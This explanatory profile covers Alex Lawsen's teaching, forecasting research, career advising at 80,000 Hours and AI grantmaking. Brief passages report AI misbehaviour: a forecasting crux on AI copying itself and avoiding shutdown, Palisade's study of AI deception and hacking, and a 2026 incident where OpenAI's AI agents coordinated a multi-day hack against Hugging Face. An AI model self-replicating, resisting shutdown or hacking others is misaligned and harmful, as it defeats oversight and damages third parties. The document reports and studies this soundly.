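# Alex Lawsen's career: teaching, forecasting, 80,000 Hours and AI grantmaking

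## How did a physics teacher come to forecasting and effective altruism?

Alex Lawsen is a senior program officer at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He finds, investigates and recommends grants, and specialises in AI company governance, meaning the rules, structures and outside checks that shape how companies building advanced AI behave. Before this job he gave careers advice, and before that he taught physics.

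Lawsen has an M.Phys., a master's-level first degree in physics, from Oxford. He taught for eight years, until about 2021. By February 2022 he was an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and gives one-on-one advice on careers that help with large global problems, now mainly AI. He became a manager there, then moved to Open Philanthropy in August 2023. According to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Alex Lawsen*, he now sits on the 80,000 Hours board. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy both have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good.

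### Teaching

Most of what is on record about Lawsen's teaching comes from his own account in one long podcast interview with the producer Keiran Harris (Harris and Lawsen 2022, *Alex Lawsen on his advice for students*). He taught for eight years, the last five at a London school that charged no fees and selected heavily for mathematical ability at 16. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen 2021) lists his affiliation as Kings Maths School, which fits that description. Every student there took further maths, a second, harder maths A level, so he could offer an extra course on everything he wished he had been taught before starting a physics degree.

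For the first two of the three terms, he introduced new material and tried to persuade students to understand it for its own sake. In the third, he turned to exams. He chose this order because students who ask from the start which sentence they will have to write in the exam end up memorising unconnected facts. He thought that was much harder than understanding the subject first and then memorising the few things that need it. He suggested that students check their understanding by explaining an idea to somebody else, or by imagining that they were explaining it to a 15-year-old, then a 10-year-old, then a five-year-old.

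Lawsen thought that revision close to exams should mostly resemble the exam, with unseen questions and no notes. Rereading notes or making prettier ones felt productive but helped little. He recommended sitting a past paper to time, then changing pen colour and continuing with extra time and notes until every question had an answer, and finally marking it and working out why each wrong answer was wrong. When he marked work himself, he often put a cross beside a conceptual error and wrote only "DUCY?", a poker player's abbreviation of "Do you see why?", because he thought the student knew enough to find the mistake unaided. For students who could not face a full paper every day, he listed tasks in order, each harder and more useful than the last, and they did the hardest one that felt manageable.

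No trial supports these methods. Lawsen told Harris that he had not looked at education research for about seven years, and he suggested trying the methods and dropping any that failed.

He taught a four-step method called OPEN for the hardest physics problems. He developed it by working backwards from what he seemed to do on difficult problems and by reading research on how other people break problems down. Students learned the steps in the first session or two and spent the rest applying them to new problems. He left the steps to a written document because he thought describing them in a podcast would be of little use.

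Much of that practice was meant to help students win places to study physics or mathematics at Oxford or Cambridge, where applicants sit a test and then solve problems aloud in front of an interviewer. Harris pointed out that places are limited, so a student who gets in with a teacher's help displaces one who had none. Lawsen said he had mixed feelings. Perhaps a majority of the students he coached would otherwise have been at a substantial disadvantage against applicants from elite fee-paying schools. Others would have been fine without him, and his help added to advantages they already had. It also never reached teenagers who lived in the wrong place, had done badly in one test at 16, or reasonably did not want a school where everyone took the same four subjects. Many of them were worse off than his own students.

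The selection was also noisy. One of the best physicists he taught failed to get into Oxford, while weaker students he had prepared got in. He did not know whether his coaching had made admissions fairer. He was sure only that every applicant should be told that practice improves scores on these tests, and he conceded that telling only some of them might not be an improvement.

### First contact with effective altruism

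Effective altruists ask of both careers and donations what changes because this particular person acted. Lawsen told Harris that the 80,000 Hours podcast was one of his first sources of information about the movement, and that he had loved it since well before he worked there. To learn more, he at one point put a bookmark to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on his phone's home screen, so that he would read it in idle moments instead of opening Instagram or Facebook.

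Lawsen said he was motivated partly by his fascination with the problem of how to do the most good. He said he also cared, in the abstract, about people not yet born, but his daily satisfaction came from helping people directly, first students and later the people he advised.

There is no record of when AI risk became central for him. He and Nuño Sempere were already borrowing concepts from AI safety research in their June 2021 paper, and by February 2022 he was naming AI safety and AI governance as fields that excited him and his colleagues. But he urged Harris's younger listeners not to pick one career from the 80,000 Hours list and spend ten years aiming only for that.

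### Forecasting and its scoring rules

Forecasting here means putting numerical probabilities on future events and scoring them for accuracy. The EA Forum's *Forecasting* page describes it as a feedback loop, because scoring predictions against what happened helps forecasters improve and shows others whom to trust. Lawsen's approach to past exam papers was similar.

Some time before September 2022, Lawsen made Introduction to Forecasting, a YouTube series for beginners. In *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress* (Trazzi, 2022), he and Trazzi discussed the importance of training one's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them occur. People train calibration by answering many questions, giving a probability that each answer is right, and then comparing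 those probabilities with how often they were right.

Lawsen's paper with Sempere, who worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is more technical. Lawsen and Sempere examined platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, where members of the public compete to predict events, and showed that the scoring can reward something other than honest and useful forecasts.

The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q, and forecasts q, has an expected score of q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q). If her average so far is 0.09, or 0.1 × 0.9, then any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% will on average make it worse, even if she knows the probability exactly. A forecast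 between 30% and 70% is certain to make it worse. At 40%, for example, the best score she can get is 0.4², or 0.16. Her average will be better if she skips the uncertain questions, which may be the ones somebody needs answered.

Other scoring rules encourage people to answer every question. Where a platform adds up each person's advantage over the other forecasters, copying the crowd's average is enough to gain. Suppose scores are squared errors, so lower is better, and one forecaster says 20% and another 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while someone who copies their mean of 40% scores 0.36. If it does not happen, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats the average either way without knowing anything about the question, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. Either Sempere or Lawsen (they do not say which)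 was a top-50 Metaculus forecaster and thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 there within a few months by copying the community median without thought. They point out that people who forecast this way seldom update their forecasts, so the crowd's number responds more slowly to news.

They also prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open is not "proper". A proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe, but on this site a forecaster can sometimes expect to do better by entering a much higher one. This affects more than the leaderboard, because the company behind the site recruits from its top 2%. It calls those recruits Superforecasters, a word that has come to mean anyone with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

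### Forecasting AGI

Lawsen appeared on Michaël Trazzi's podcast, The Inside View, in September 2022. In *About*, Trazzi contrasts the inside view, a prediction based on understanding the details of a problem, with the outside view, a prediction based on how similar situations turned out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. It is hard to predict with either view, and nothing like it has arrived before.

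Sceptics of AGI often argue from the outside view that things mostly carry on as they are, so anyone who predicts something as strange as AGI within decades bears a heavy burden of proof. Lawsen replied that carrying on as before should mean extending existing trends, and that several of them point to something very strange quite soon. Economic growth is the usual example. The growth rate has itself risen over the long run of history, and extending that trend implies that growth will keep accelerating rather than level off at a few per cent a year.

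Lawsen did not think growth models were enough to predict when AGI would arrive. Someone who expects AGI by 2050, followed by explosive growth, is relying on a causal account of how AI develops, and a fitted curve cannot replace that account. In the Trazzi interview, Lawsen said growth models only give a reason to watch the next few decades closely. That seems right, because the models remove the sceptic's claim to the default position without making any other view the default.

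They also discussed the Metaculus forecasts for AGI. In 2022, the community's median date had moved closer after a run of impressive results, including the language models Chinchilla and PaLM. A friend of Lawsen's had checked whether this was only due to an influx of excited newcomers, and found that the median had also moved closer among people who had forecast on the question before the news.

It is harder to say whether they had changed them by the right amount. Evidence for short timelines, the belief that AGI will arrive within a few years, tends to come from occasional, noticeable events, while the evidence against them is mostly that nothing happens. A careful forecaster should therefore lower the probability of short timelines very slightly on each quiet day and occasionally raise it by a lot. Lawsen suspected that people forget the small reductions. He also warned against jumping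 to near-certainty after four upward moves in a row.

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that timelines are short. The chance of a visible breakthrough each month is 10% if timelines are short and 2% if they are not.

- The overall chance of a breakthrough this month is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 4.4%. If one comes, belief rises to 0.030 / 0.044, about 68%.
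- The chance of a quiet month is 95.6%. After one, belief falls to 0.270 / 0.956, about 28%.
- Weighting each result by its chance gives 0.044 × 68% + 0.956 × 28%, which comes back to 30% before rounding.

The last line must hold for anyone with consistent beliefs, because a person who expects next month's evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it today. The small drops from quiet months add up, and about nineteen of them cancel one breakthrough. After eleven quiet months and one breakthrough, belief should be roughly 46%, but someone who ignored the quiet months would be at 68%. The more progress a person expects, the more a lull should count. If short timelines implied a 50% monthly chance of a breakthrough, a single quiet month would lower belief from 30% to 18%.

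This does not show that Metaculus users overreacted in 2022, because a well-run forecast would also make several large moves in the same direction if the breakthroughs kept coming.

### The study of disagreement over AI risk

In April and May 2023 Lawsen took part in an experiment on why informed people disagree so widely about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to locate the source of their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, chose two camps of eleven participants that disagreed strongly with each other about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested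 the members of the concerned camp. Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
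| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The camps barely converged, and some of the change in their estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited policymakers' and the public's new attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's views on the larger question. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

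Both camps expected very powerful AI this century, but they disagreed about how fast things would go wrong afterwards, if they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary for the EA Forum, also describes a difference in temperament. The concerned camp put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

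David Mathers, a forecaster who had worked on an earlier tournament by the same institute, argued in the comments that proponents of a complex argument for doom should trust it less if smart people with good records and no particular reason for bias spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. He was not claiming that the sceptics' own figure was right.

Lawsen disagreed in comments collected in *All of alex lawsen's Comments + Replies*. By then he worked for the study's funder. He thought it odd to describe these superforecasters as having no reason for bias, because the researchers had picked them for giving AI catastrophe a low probability. He didn't object to the design, which he had understood as a participant and which was the point of the exercise. But he wrote that failing to persuade superforecasters drawn at random and failing to persuade people picked for disagreeing are "very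 different pieces of evidence."

Mathers conceded the point about selection but cited the earlier tournament, held in 2022, where superforecasters had been selected in a way that was closer to random. Further argument had not changed their forecasts either, and their median of about 0.3% was not far above that of the later, hand-picked group. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical camp separately argued that people who start low can still move up a few points when they find flaws in their earlier thinking, but that these forecasters had not moved up.

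Lawsen has the stronger argument on the narrow question. According to Mathers, the sceptical superforecasters had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, so choosing those who still gave low numbers meant choosing people whom the arguments had already failed to persuade. Failing to persuade them again is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Mathers's evidence from 2022 doesn't have that problem, and it provides most of the support for the sceptical case.

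Lawsen also had doubts about how much weight a superforecaster's record should carry here. The sceptics had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and several members of the concerned camp had records as good or better. He still expected the sceptics as a group to do slightly better on ordinary, non-AI questions over the following two years. The 2022 superforecasters have since done badly on AI itself. A follow-up in September 2025 showed that they had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve, according to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry in You On AI Field Guide. The experts had also underestimated near-term progress.

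## What did he do at 80,000 Hours?

Lawsen joined 80,000 Hours in 2021, around the time he left teaching. Banu's *80,000 Hours wants to talk to more people than ever* (2021) named him and Matt Reardon, a lawyer, as the two advisers hired that year. 80,000 Hours' advisers held over 800 calls in 2021, a record, and spoke to about half of the people who applied, according to its *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022). In 2022 they held three times as many calls as in 2020 (80,000 Hours, 2023).

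Advisers also reviewed applications, worked to improve the service and wrote articles, according to 80,000 Hours' job advert *Open position*. Lawsen's *Know what you're optimising for* (2022) collected ideas he often discussed on calls.

He later managed other advisers while still taking calls himself. In September 2023, about a month after he left, Lawsen wrote that he had been managing the team's four advisers and had hired two of them. His manager was Michelle Hutchinson, who ran the team. He thought he had learned more from her than from anyone else in his career. There is no record of the month he joined or the date he became a manager.

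### How an advising call worked

The calls were free and suited people early or midway through a career who were open to working on one of the problems 80,000 Hours ranked highest. Before the call, each person filled in a document about what they meant by positive impact, which problems they wanted to work on and which careers appealed to them. 80,000 Hours reported in a guide for applicants that people consistently named this document as one of the most valuable parts of the process, and it offered a copy to anyone who wanted to fill it in alone.

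The notes often lacked detail, so Lawsen trained advisers to begin with questions that filled the gaps. The adviser checked their understanding with the person and quickly settled on a version that was good enough to proceed. With someone early in their career, they usually discussed the person's current path, then set skills and experience aside and considered what the world needed. They then discussed which of those needs the person could help meet, compared the options and wrote a plan with dates.

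Lawsen described the typical advice as next steps, tests to run and things to read, with reasons. Advisers seldom laid out a career path for the next ten years. They did not usually edit CVs or rehearse interviews, because they wanted to help people choose well, not beat other applicants to a job. But they introduced people to specialists and, with permission, recommended them to organisations that were hiring. Hutchinson (2024), in *How to have high impact conversations*, called introductions one of the biggest ways the team helped. The team sent a feedback form straight after the call and further surveys later.

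On calls, Lawsen tried to say what he believed, why, and how confident he was. He thought it would be a big mistake to see his side of a call as "charismatic persuasion". If somebody's preferred location conflicted with the job they wanted, he pointed this out but usually left them to settle it with the other people it affected. He also looked for ways to stop people deferring to him when they shouldn't.

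### Could the advice do harm?

In September 2023 Hoskin invited questions on the EA Forum in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*. A full-time adviser took about 400 calls a year and, by one team member's estimate, spent two and a quarter hours on each person, including preparation and follow-up emails. One commenter thought a few pages of notes and a single call were often too little to understand someone's needs, and that an adviser might press a person towards work that did not suit them. The commenter added that the person might then keep quiet about it, because the adviser could offer valuable introductions and was passing candidates' names to employers. The commenter had had a good call, but had heard second- and third-hand of a handful of bad ones.

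The worry about pressure had some basis. When asked how often they steered people away from AI safety, the team said they were certainly more likely to steer people towards it, but would explore other options with someone who was burnt out or uninterested.

Lawsen replied at length. He agreed that advisers often knew little about a person, sometimes less than the commenter supposed. In his experience, though, they spent much more time relieving pressure than adding to it. He then listed the safeguards:

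- The team recorded the overwhelming majority of calls, with permission, and shared many of them with colleagues for comment. Lawsen estimated that he had given substantive feedback on more than 100. Colleagues had commented on his own calls too, and one warned him that his tone might have come across as "teacher-y".
- People could report harm in surveys. The form sent straight after a call was not anonymous, since its timing could give the person away, but later surveys offered anonymity. Among the few who reported harm, the commonest reason was the disappointment of being turned down for a call. Lawsen noted that people with complaints might not have answered.
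- He had twice spent between five and ten hours investigating concerns about current or former advisers, and was satisfied both times that no continuing risk remained.
- He had worked with the effective altruism community's health team to prevent harm from introductions, and had stopped some of them.

Recordings are a good way to catch false claims or tactless remarks. They are less useful for judging whether advice suited the person, which may take years to find out. A colleague who shares the adviser's priorities may also not notice when the adviser pushes those priorities on someone. The anonymous surveys address the commenter's second worry better, but only for people who fill them in.

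This is also an insider's account, and Hutchinson, who agreed that it was accurate, ran the team. There is little outside evidence. Two people who commented on Banu's announcement had found it easier to consider an unconventional career after talking to somebody who took the ideas seriously. A reader of the applicants' guide complained that the advisers seemed to have little professional experience. *Towards better EA career advice*, an essay on the EA Forum, reports that many of the writer's friends usually felt demoralised after reading the 80,000 Hours website, but that complaint is about the site, not the calls. One adviser on Hoskin's team reported that 97% of the people they had advised rated the call at least "somewhat useful", but this figure comes from the team's own feedback, and neither it nor the other evidence measures how people's careers turned out.

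### Four career mistakes

Before he left, Lawsen recorded a long interview with Luisa Rodriguez about mistakes he had noticed among the people he advised. 80,000 Hours published it on 6 September 2023 as *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*. He thought many of the ten mistakes happened because people notice that conventional wisdom is slightly wrong and then move much too far from it. 80,000 Hours gave this idea the heading "going too far in a good direction".

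One example is taking 80,000 Hours' own rankings too seriously. Technical AI safety research then topped its list of careers, and some readers concluded that they had to do it. Lawsen replied that a ranking of jobs would settle the matter only if everyone were equally good at all of them. People differ greatly in personal fit, meaning how well their ability, interest and motivation suit a particular job. Technical AI safety already had plenty of people who were fairly good at mathematics and programming, but was short of people who were excellent at one specific thing. He described a very fast programmer who hears that the real value lies in abstract, almost philosophical research, and gives up the work they are best at to attempt it. Even so, he did not want more warnings on the website. He wrote in a later comment that parts of it already had more caveats than he would use, and that adding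 more could be patronising.

He also thought people were "not trying hard enough to fail". A career test is useful only if it could show that the career is wrong for you, and many people hold something back so that they never have to find out. Someone who wants to write for a living might post an anonymous draft every six months and still have no idea after two years how good they are. Lawsen preferred a short, intense trial, such as spending ten hours over a weekend summarising part of a field and then asking people who know it whether the result is nonsense. Because failure hurts, he told people without a secure fallback to arrange one first.

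Other people turned down jobs because they thought they were replaceable. 80,000 Hours had popularised this idea using the example of medicine, where the number of places at medical school is fixed, so if one student stays away, someone only slightly worse at entrance exams takes the place. In the 80,000 Hours interview Lawsen gave two reasons why this reasoning often fails for jobs aimed at doing good. The best candidate may be far better than the next, especially where a job needs several skills. And if the best candidate takes the job, the runner-up, who probably cares about the same problem, is free to do something else useful. He told people to apply wherever they thought they would do the most good and let employers choose. Replaceability mattered to him mainly when someone held two equally good offers. If one employer has three other strong candidates and the other has searched for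 nine months without finding anyone, the second needs that person more.

The argument about the runner-up is weaker where good applicants far outnumber jobs, since a displaced candidate may not find another useful job. Hoskin's team acknowledged that month that AI safety had too few mentorship and job openings. This shortage does not weaken Lawsen's point about large differences between candidates.

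Lastly, some people felt obliged to work on AI at once. Lawsen accepted that people should not plan a decade of preparation if they were certain that AGI would arrive within a few years and that all later work would be useless. But people who say they have ten-year timelines usually mean a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and the most likely year for AGI need not be the year in which they can do the most. If someone needs five years of training to be any help, the chance that AGI comes sooner should not change their plan, because they could not help in that case anyway. Most often, he saw people take organising work they disliked because it might help slightly sooner, when they should have been finding out whether they could do research. He made an exception for anyone offered the work they were aiming for, since doing it is also good training.

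### Does a PhD depend on timelines?

Lawsen had already made a version of this argument with numbers in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He started from a Metaculus forecast for AGI with a median of July 2027. The forecast gave only a 7% chance of AGI arriving in 2027 itself, and a 41% chance of it arriving after January 2029, six years after his calculation. It also gave a 9% chance that something had already met the question's definition of AGI.

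Suppose a PhD delays a career by six years, and work done after AGI is worthless. If we leave out the 9%, there is a 45% chance (41/91) that AGI has not arrived when the PhD ends. On this model the delayed career keeps 45% of its value, so the PhD is worth doing if it makes the person at least about 2.2 times as effective (1/0.45).

Treating a 45% chance of finishing the PhD before AGI as 45% of the career's value is a simplification. It is exact if the career has no fixed end and the yearly chance of AGI stays constant, because someone who finishes the PhD before AGI can then expect as many useful years as when they started. But the forecast implies a yearly chance of about 12% for the first six years and about 6% from then until 2050. If the 6% continues, and every year of work before AGI in a forty-year career counts equally, the delayed career keeps about 60% of its value. The PhD then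 has to make the person only about two-thirds more effective to make up for the delay.

Lawsen thought the forecast was too unreliable to trust that closely. He saw this as a reason to spread the probability over more years, which makes any single date a worse guide. He also thought it was an exaggeration to count a PhD as six lost years, because PhD students produce research and people who go straight into a job spend their first years learning too. Some careers require a PhD, so people who skip it end up in a different career rather than starting the same one sooner. Supervisors, research groups and students vary so much that personal fit could easily matter more than the date of AGI. But he advised people to check first whether they could do the job without a PhD, and warned that it is harder to work on the most advanced AI models in a university than in industry.

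Tristan Cook, a commenter, objected that this did not support the title, because if timelines shorten, fewer people should do PhDs and each should need a better fit to justify one. Lawsen answered that timelines had little effect on the value of the options, while fit had a large one. He also doubted that anyone could sensibly plan what share of a community should do each thing, but admitted he had not argued for this.

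Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, disputed the assumption that a year's work is equally valuable whenever it happens. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. Work to build a field is worth more while the field is small, so each year's delay might reduce its value by 10–20%, and a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work a decade from now. Research also has steps that must be done in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. If Todd's 10–20% annual loss applied to all of a person's work, the improvement needed in Lawsen's simple model would rise from 2.2 times to between 4 and 6.6 times.

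Lawsen accepted that he had left this out, but said he had also left out factors on the other side. He argued that work after AGI is probably worth something, and that a PhD replaces a person's most junior years and does not push back all the later ones. As AGI gets closer, researchers will have a better idea of what it looks like, and experienced research leads may become more useful as newcomers arrive who need direction. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned reasons why later work could be worth more.

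Cook was right about the title, because the model is sensitive to timelines. Someone who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within six years keeps only 20% of the delayed career's value, so a PhD would have to make them five times as effective to make up for the delay. Todd's version is more accurate, since it says that moving a median from 25 years to 20 hardly matters but the probability of AGI within ten years can matter a great deal. Lawsen's advice suits people whose probabilities are spread over decades.

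### 80,000 Hours since he left

80,000 Hours has since put much more weight on AI. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it had narrowed its main focus to helping people make the transition to AGI go safely. It also described a new section of its website on AI and plans to release many more podcasts about it. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, on the EA Forum, the head of advising wrote that the team would still talk to people considering its other top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI. *Open position*, a more recent 80,000 Hours advert for advisers, describes the problems its callers work on as largely AI safety, with a smaller share for biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

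These changes make AI more urgent relative to other problems, but they don't determine how long a particular person should train before working on it. Lawsen's seat on the board is not evidence that he has changed his mind about PhDs.

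## What does he do as an AI grantmaker?

Lawsen left 80,000 Hours in August 2023 to work on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. By about spring 2024 he was managing a colleague on its AI governance and policy team, and he was still working with that team in November 2025. That month, *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) advertised for an associate program officer to work with him on topics including information security, tests of what AI models can do, and safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond.

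By 3 January 2026 his Coefficient Giving profile listed his present title, senior program officer for Short Timelines Special Projects, so he probably changed teams in the six or seven weeks after the advert. There is no record of when he became a senior program officer. Staff at that rank either run a whole program area within a larger team or lead a small team.

The funder took the name Coefficient Giving in the same period. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the new name reflected its growing work with many donors. Its largest partner is still Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025.

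### How a proposal becomes a grant

Program officers recommend grants, and Good Ventures or another donor supplies the money. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which opened in 2024, sets out the usual route:

1. The applicant spends up to an hour on an expression of interest. Staff look mainly at whether the plan could plausibly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, what the applicant has done before and how good their judgement seems. Most applicants hear back within a week.
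2. If the idea looks promising, the applicant writes a full proposal, which takes two to six hours. Staff aim to decide within three weeks whether to investigate it.
3. A grant investigator takes over. The investigator questions the applicant, helps to revise the plan, settles the budget and looks harder at costs and at what could go wrong.
4. If the investigator favours the grant, somebody else at the funder must also approve it. Lawyers complete their checks before any money moves.

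Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advert, describes an investigation as a practical research project on whether to fund something "and at what level". A first grant is typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. The funder can renew it, perhaps for a larger amount, once there is more evidence about the work. Organisations that want general support, which they can spend as they choose, must meet a higher standard than those that want money for one project.

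Staff time limits this system more than money does. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy had so many strong applications that it raised its bar and said it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. One of Lawsen's colleagues said in 2025 that grants often waited for busy senior staff to approve them. Junior grantmakers spent longer on each investigation so that senior staff would not need to ask follow-up questions.

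The funder has since sped up. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved a $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of the AI staff estimated that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

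Faster approval lets good projects start sooner. It also makes each investigator's judgement matter more, because fewer colleagues can catch a mistake.

### The Palisade grant

Lawsen is on record as the investigator of one grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended for Palisade Research. He mentioned his role in an EA Forum comment soon after the recommendation, adding that he was happy to see "Michael" include Palisade in a personal top five.

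He was probably replying to Michael Dickens, who wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (November 2024) that he now gave more priority to AI risk. Dickens thought there was a disturbingly high chance that superintelligent AI would arrive before researchers learned to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, so he found policy work more promising.

If that is the right thread, the grant was the $1,680,000 listed in Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support* (2024). Open Philanthropy recommended it in June 2024 and changed the amount that August. Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support* (2024) describes Palisade as studying AI capabilities to understand how people could misuse current systems and how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion affect the risk of catastrophe.

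Because this was general support, Lawsen had to judge Palisade as an organisation, not just one proposed study. He sounds enthusiastic in his comment but gives no reasons, so we can't tell which part of the case persuaded him. Dickens's support is mild evidence in the grant's favour, since he was choosing where to put his own money.

Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,843,463 in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, 2025). This suggests that it was pleased with the first year, but there is no evidence that Lawsen was involved in the second grant.

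He has almost certainly worked on other grants, since a colleague has described working with him on large, complex ones, without naming them. In its 2026 announcement, Coefficient Giving named the staff behind two of its biggest recent AI grants, over $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, and he is not among them.

### What he is like to work for

When Rosenfeld and maura advertised the job with Lawsen, he commented that he was excited about it. He also pointed candidates to a comment by Catherine, whom he had managed for about a year and a half.

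Catherine wrote that he was easily the best manager she had had, though she had not had many. He gave her detailed comments on a call for proposals on AI evaluations, from its scope to the writing. They then worked together on safety frameworks, mapping the field and looking for gaps that new organisations could fill, which was one of her favourite projects at the funder.

She liked that he explained his reasoning and pointed out which assumptions mattered most, because this made it easy to disagree with him. He pressed her to form her own view before she heard his. As a careers adviser, he had also worried about people deferring to him and looked for ways to stop it.

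She listed drawbacks too. He worked a lot, which could stress someone who felt they should do the same, although he had never pressed her to and often told her to drop things. He was less organised than others in similar positions and found it easier to sprint on urgent work than to keep up with duller tasks. The new recruit was partly meant to help with this. She also thought someone who found disagreement hard might mistake his speed for certainty.

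Catherine showed Lawsen the comment before posting it, and he asked for no changes. A reference that a manager passes to job candidates is hardly neutral, but the faults she describes are specific, and she could easily have left them out.

### The Short Timelines team

Claire Zabel, who had run the funder's work to bring people into the field for six years, started Lawsen's present team in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's page *Claire Zabel*, the team aims to find and carry out new initiatives that would help most if transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives soon. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams each cover a theme, such as technical safety or policy, and fund work for both early and late arrival dates.

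Zabel's team makes grants but relies on them less than the other teams do. Its members may decide that an organisation ought to exist, write the proposal themselves, then look for a founder. They also research strategy, recruit people for important posts, bring together senior people who work on related problems, and deal with for-profit companies when a charity is unsuitable.

The team has grown quickly. Max Daniel, another senior program officer, has been at the funder since 2022 (Coefficient Giving, *Max Daniel*). Ben Goldhaber, who like Lawsen concentrates on AI company governance, joined in April 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Ben Goldhaber*). A chief of staff and a senior program associate followed in May (Coefficient Giving, *Moritz von Knebel*; Coefficient Giving, *Rohan Subramani*).

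Lawsen's move to this team is compatible with his earlier career advice, which warned people against planning their lives around one early date for AGI. A funder can prepare for early AGI without thinking it the most likely outcome, as long as the chance is substantial and too few others are preparing. A large funder can also split its money between preparing for early and late AGI more easily than one person can split a career.

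Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations. It appears to be separate from the work of Zabel's team, although it sounds similar. Ryan Fugate led it, and Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* ends with the names Emily, Jake and Ryan and mentions neither Zabel nor Lawsen.

### What AI company governance covers

Companies that build advanced AI decide for themselves many of the questions that matter most for safety, such as which tests to run before a release and whom to tell when something goes wrong. The 2024 call for proposals gave several examples of practices that companies could adopt voluntarily or that governments could require:

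- tests for dangerous abilities;
- "if-then commitments", in which a company promises in advance to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability;
- procedures for reporting incidents;
- audits by third parties.

A good commitment of this kind also needs a good test. If a company promises stronger security once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, somebody has to measure that ability reliably, and somebody outside the company has to be able to check whether the stronger security is in place.

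In late 2025 Coefficient Giving advertised for someone to lead or help lead its work in this area. *Program Officer / Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation* describes support for organisations that work with AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models. It also covers shared tools, including Inspect, open-source software for running such tests, which Lawsen had recommended to someone on the EA Forum. The recruit would spend most of their time planning projects and finding people to run them, and would need to understand what the companies' safety staff wanted and what obstacles they faced.

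The advert placed this work in the AI governance and policy team and did not mention Lawsen, although he and Catherine had been working on safety frameworks there. There is no record of how he and his former team now divide work on the subject.

In 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate a hack lasting several days that its AI agents had coordinated against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct the investigation. Coefficient Giving's funding means that Redwood can do this kind of outside scrutiny without relying on fees from the companies it examines. But Redwood still needed OpenAI to give it access, which a grant cannot guarantee.

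### The 80,000 Hours board and the weight of one funder

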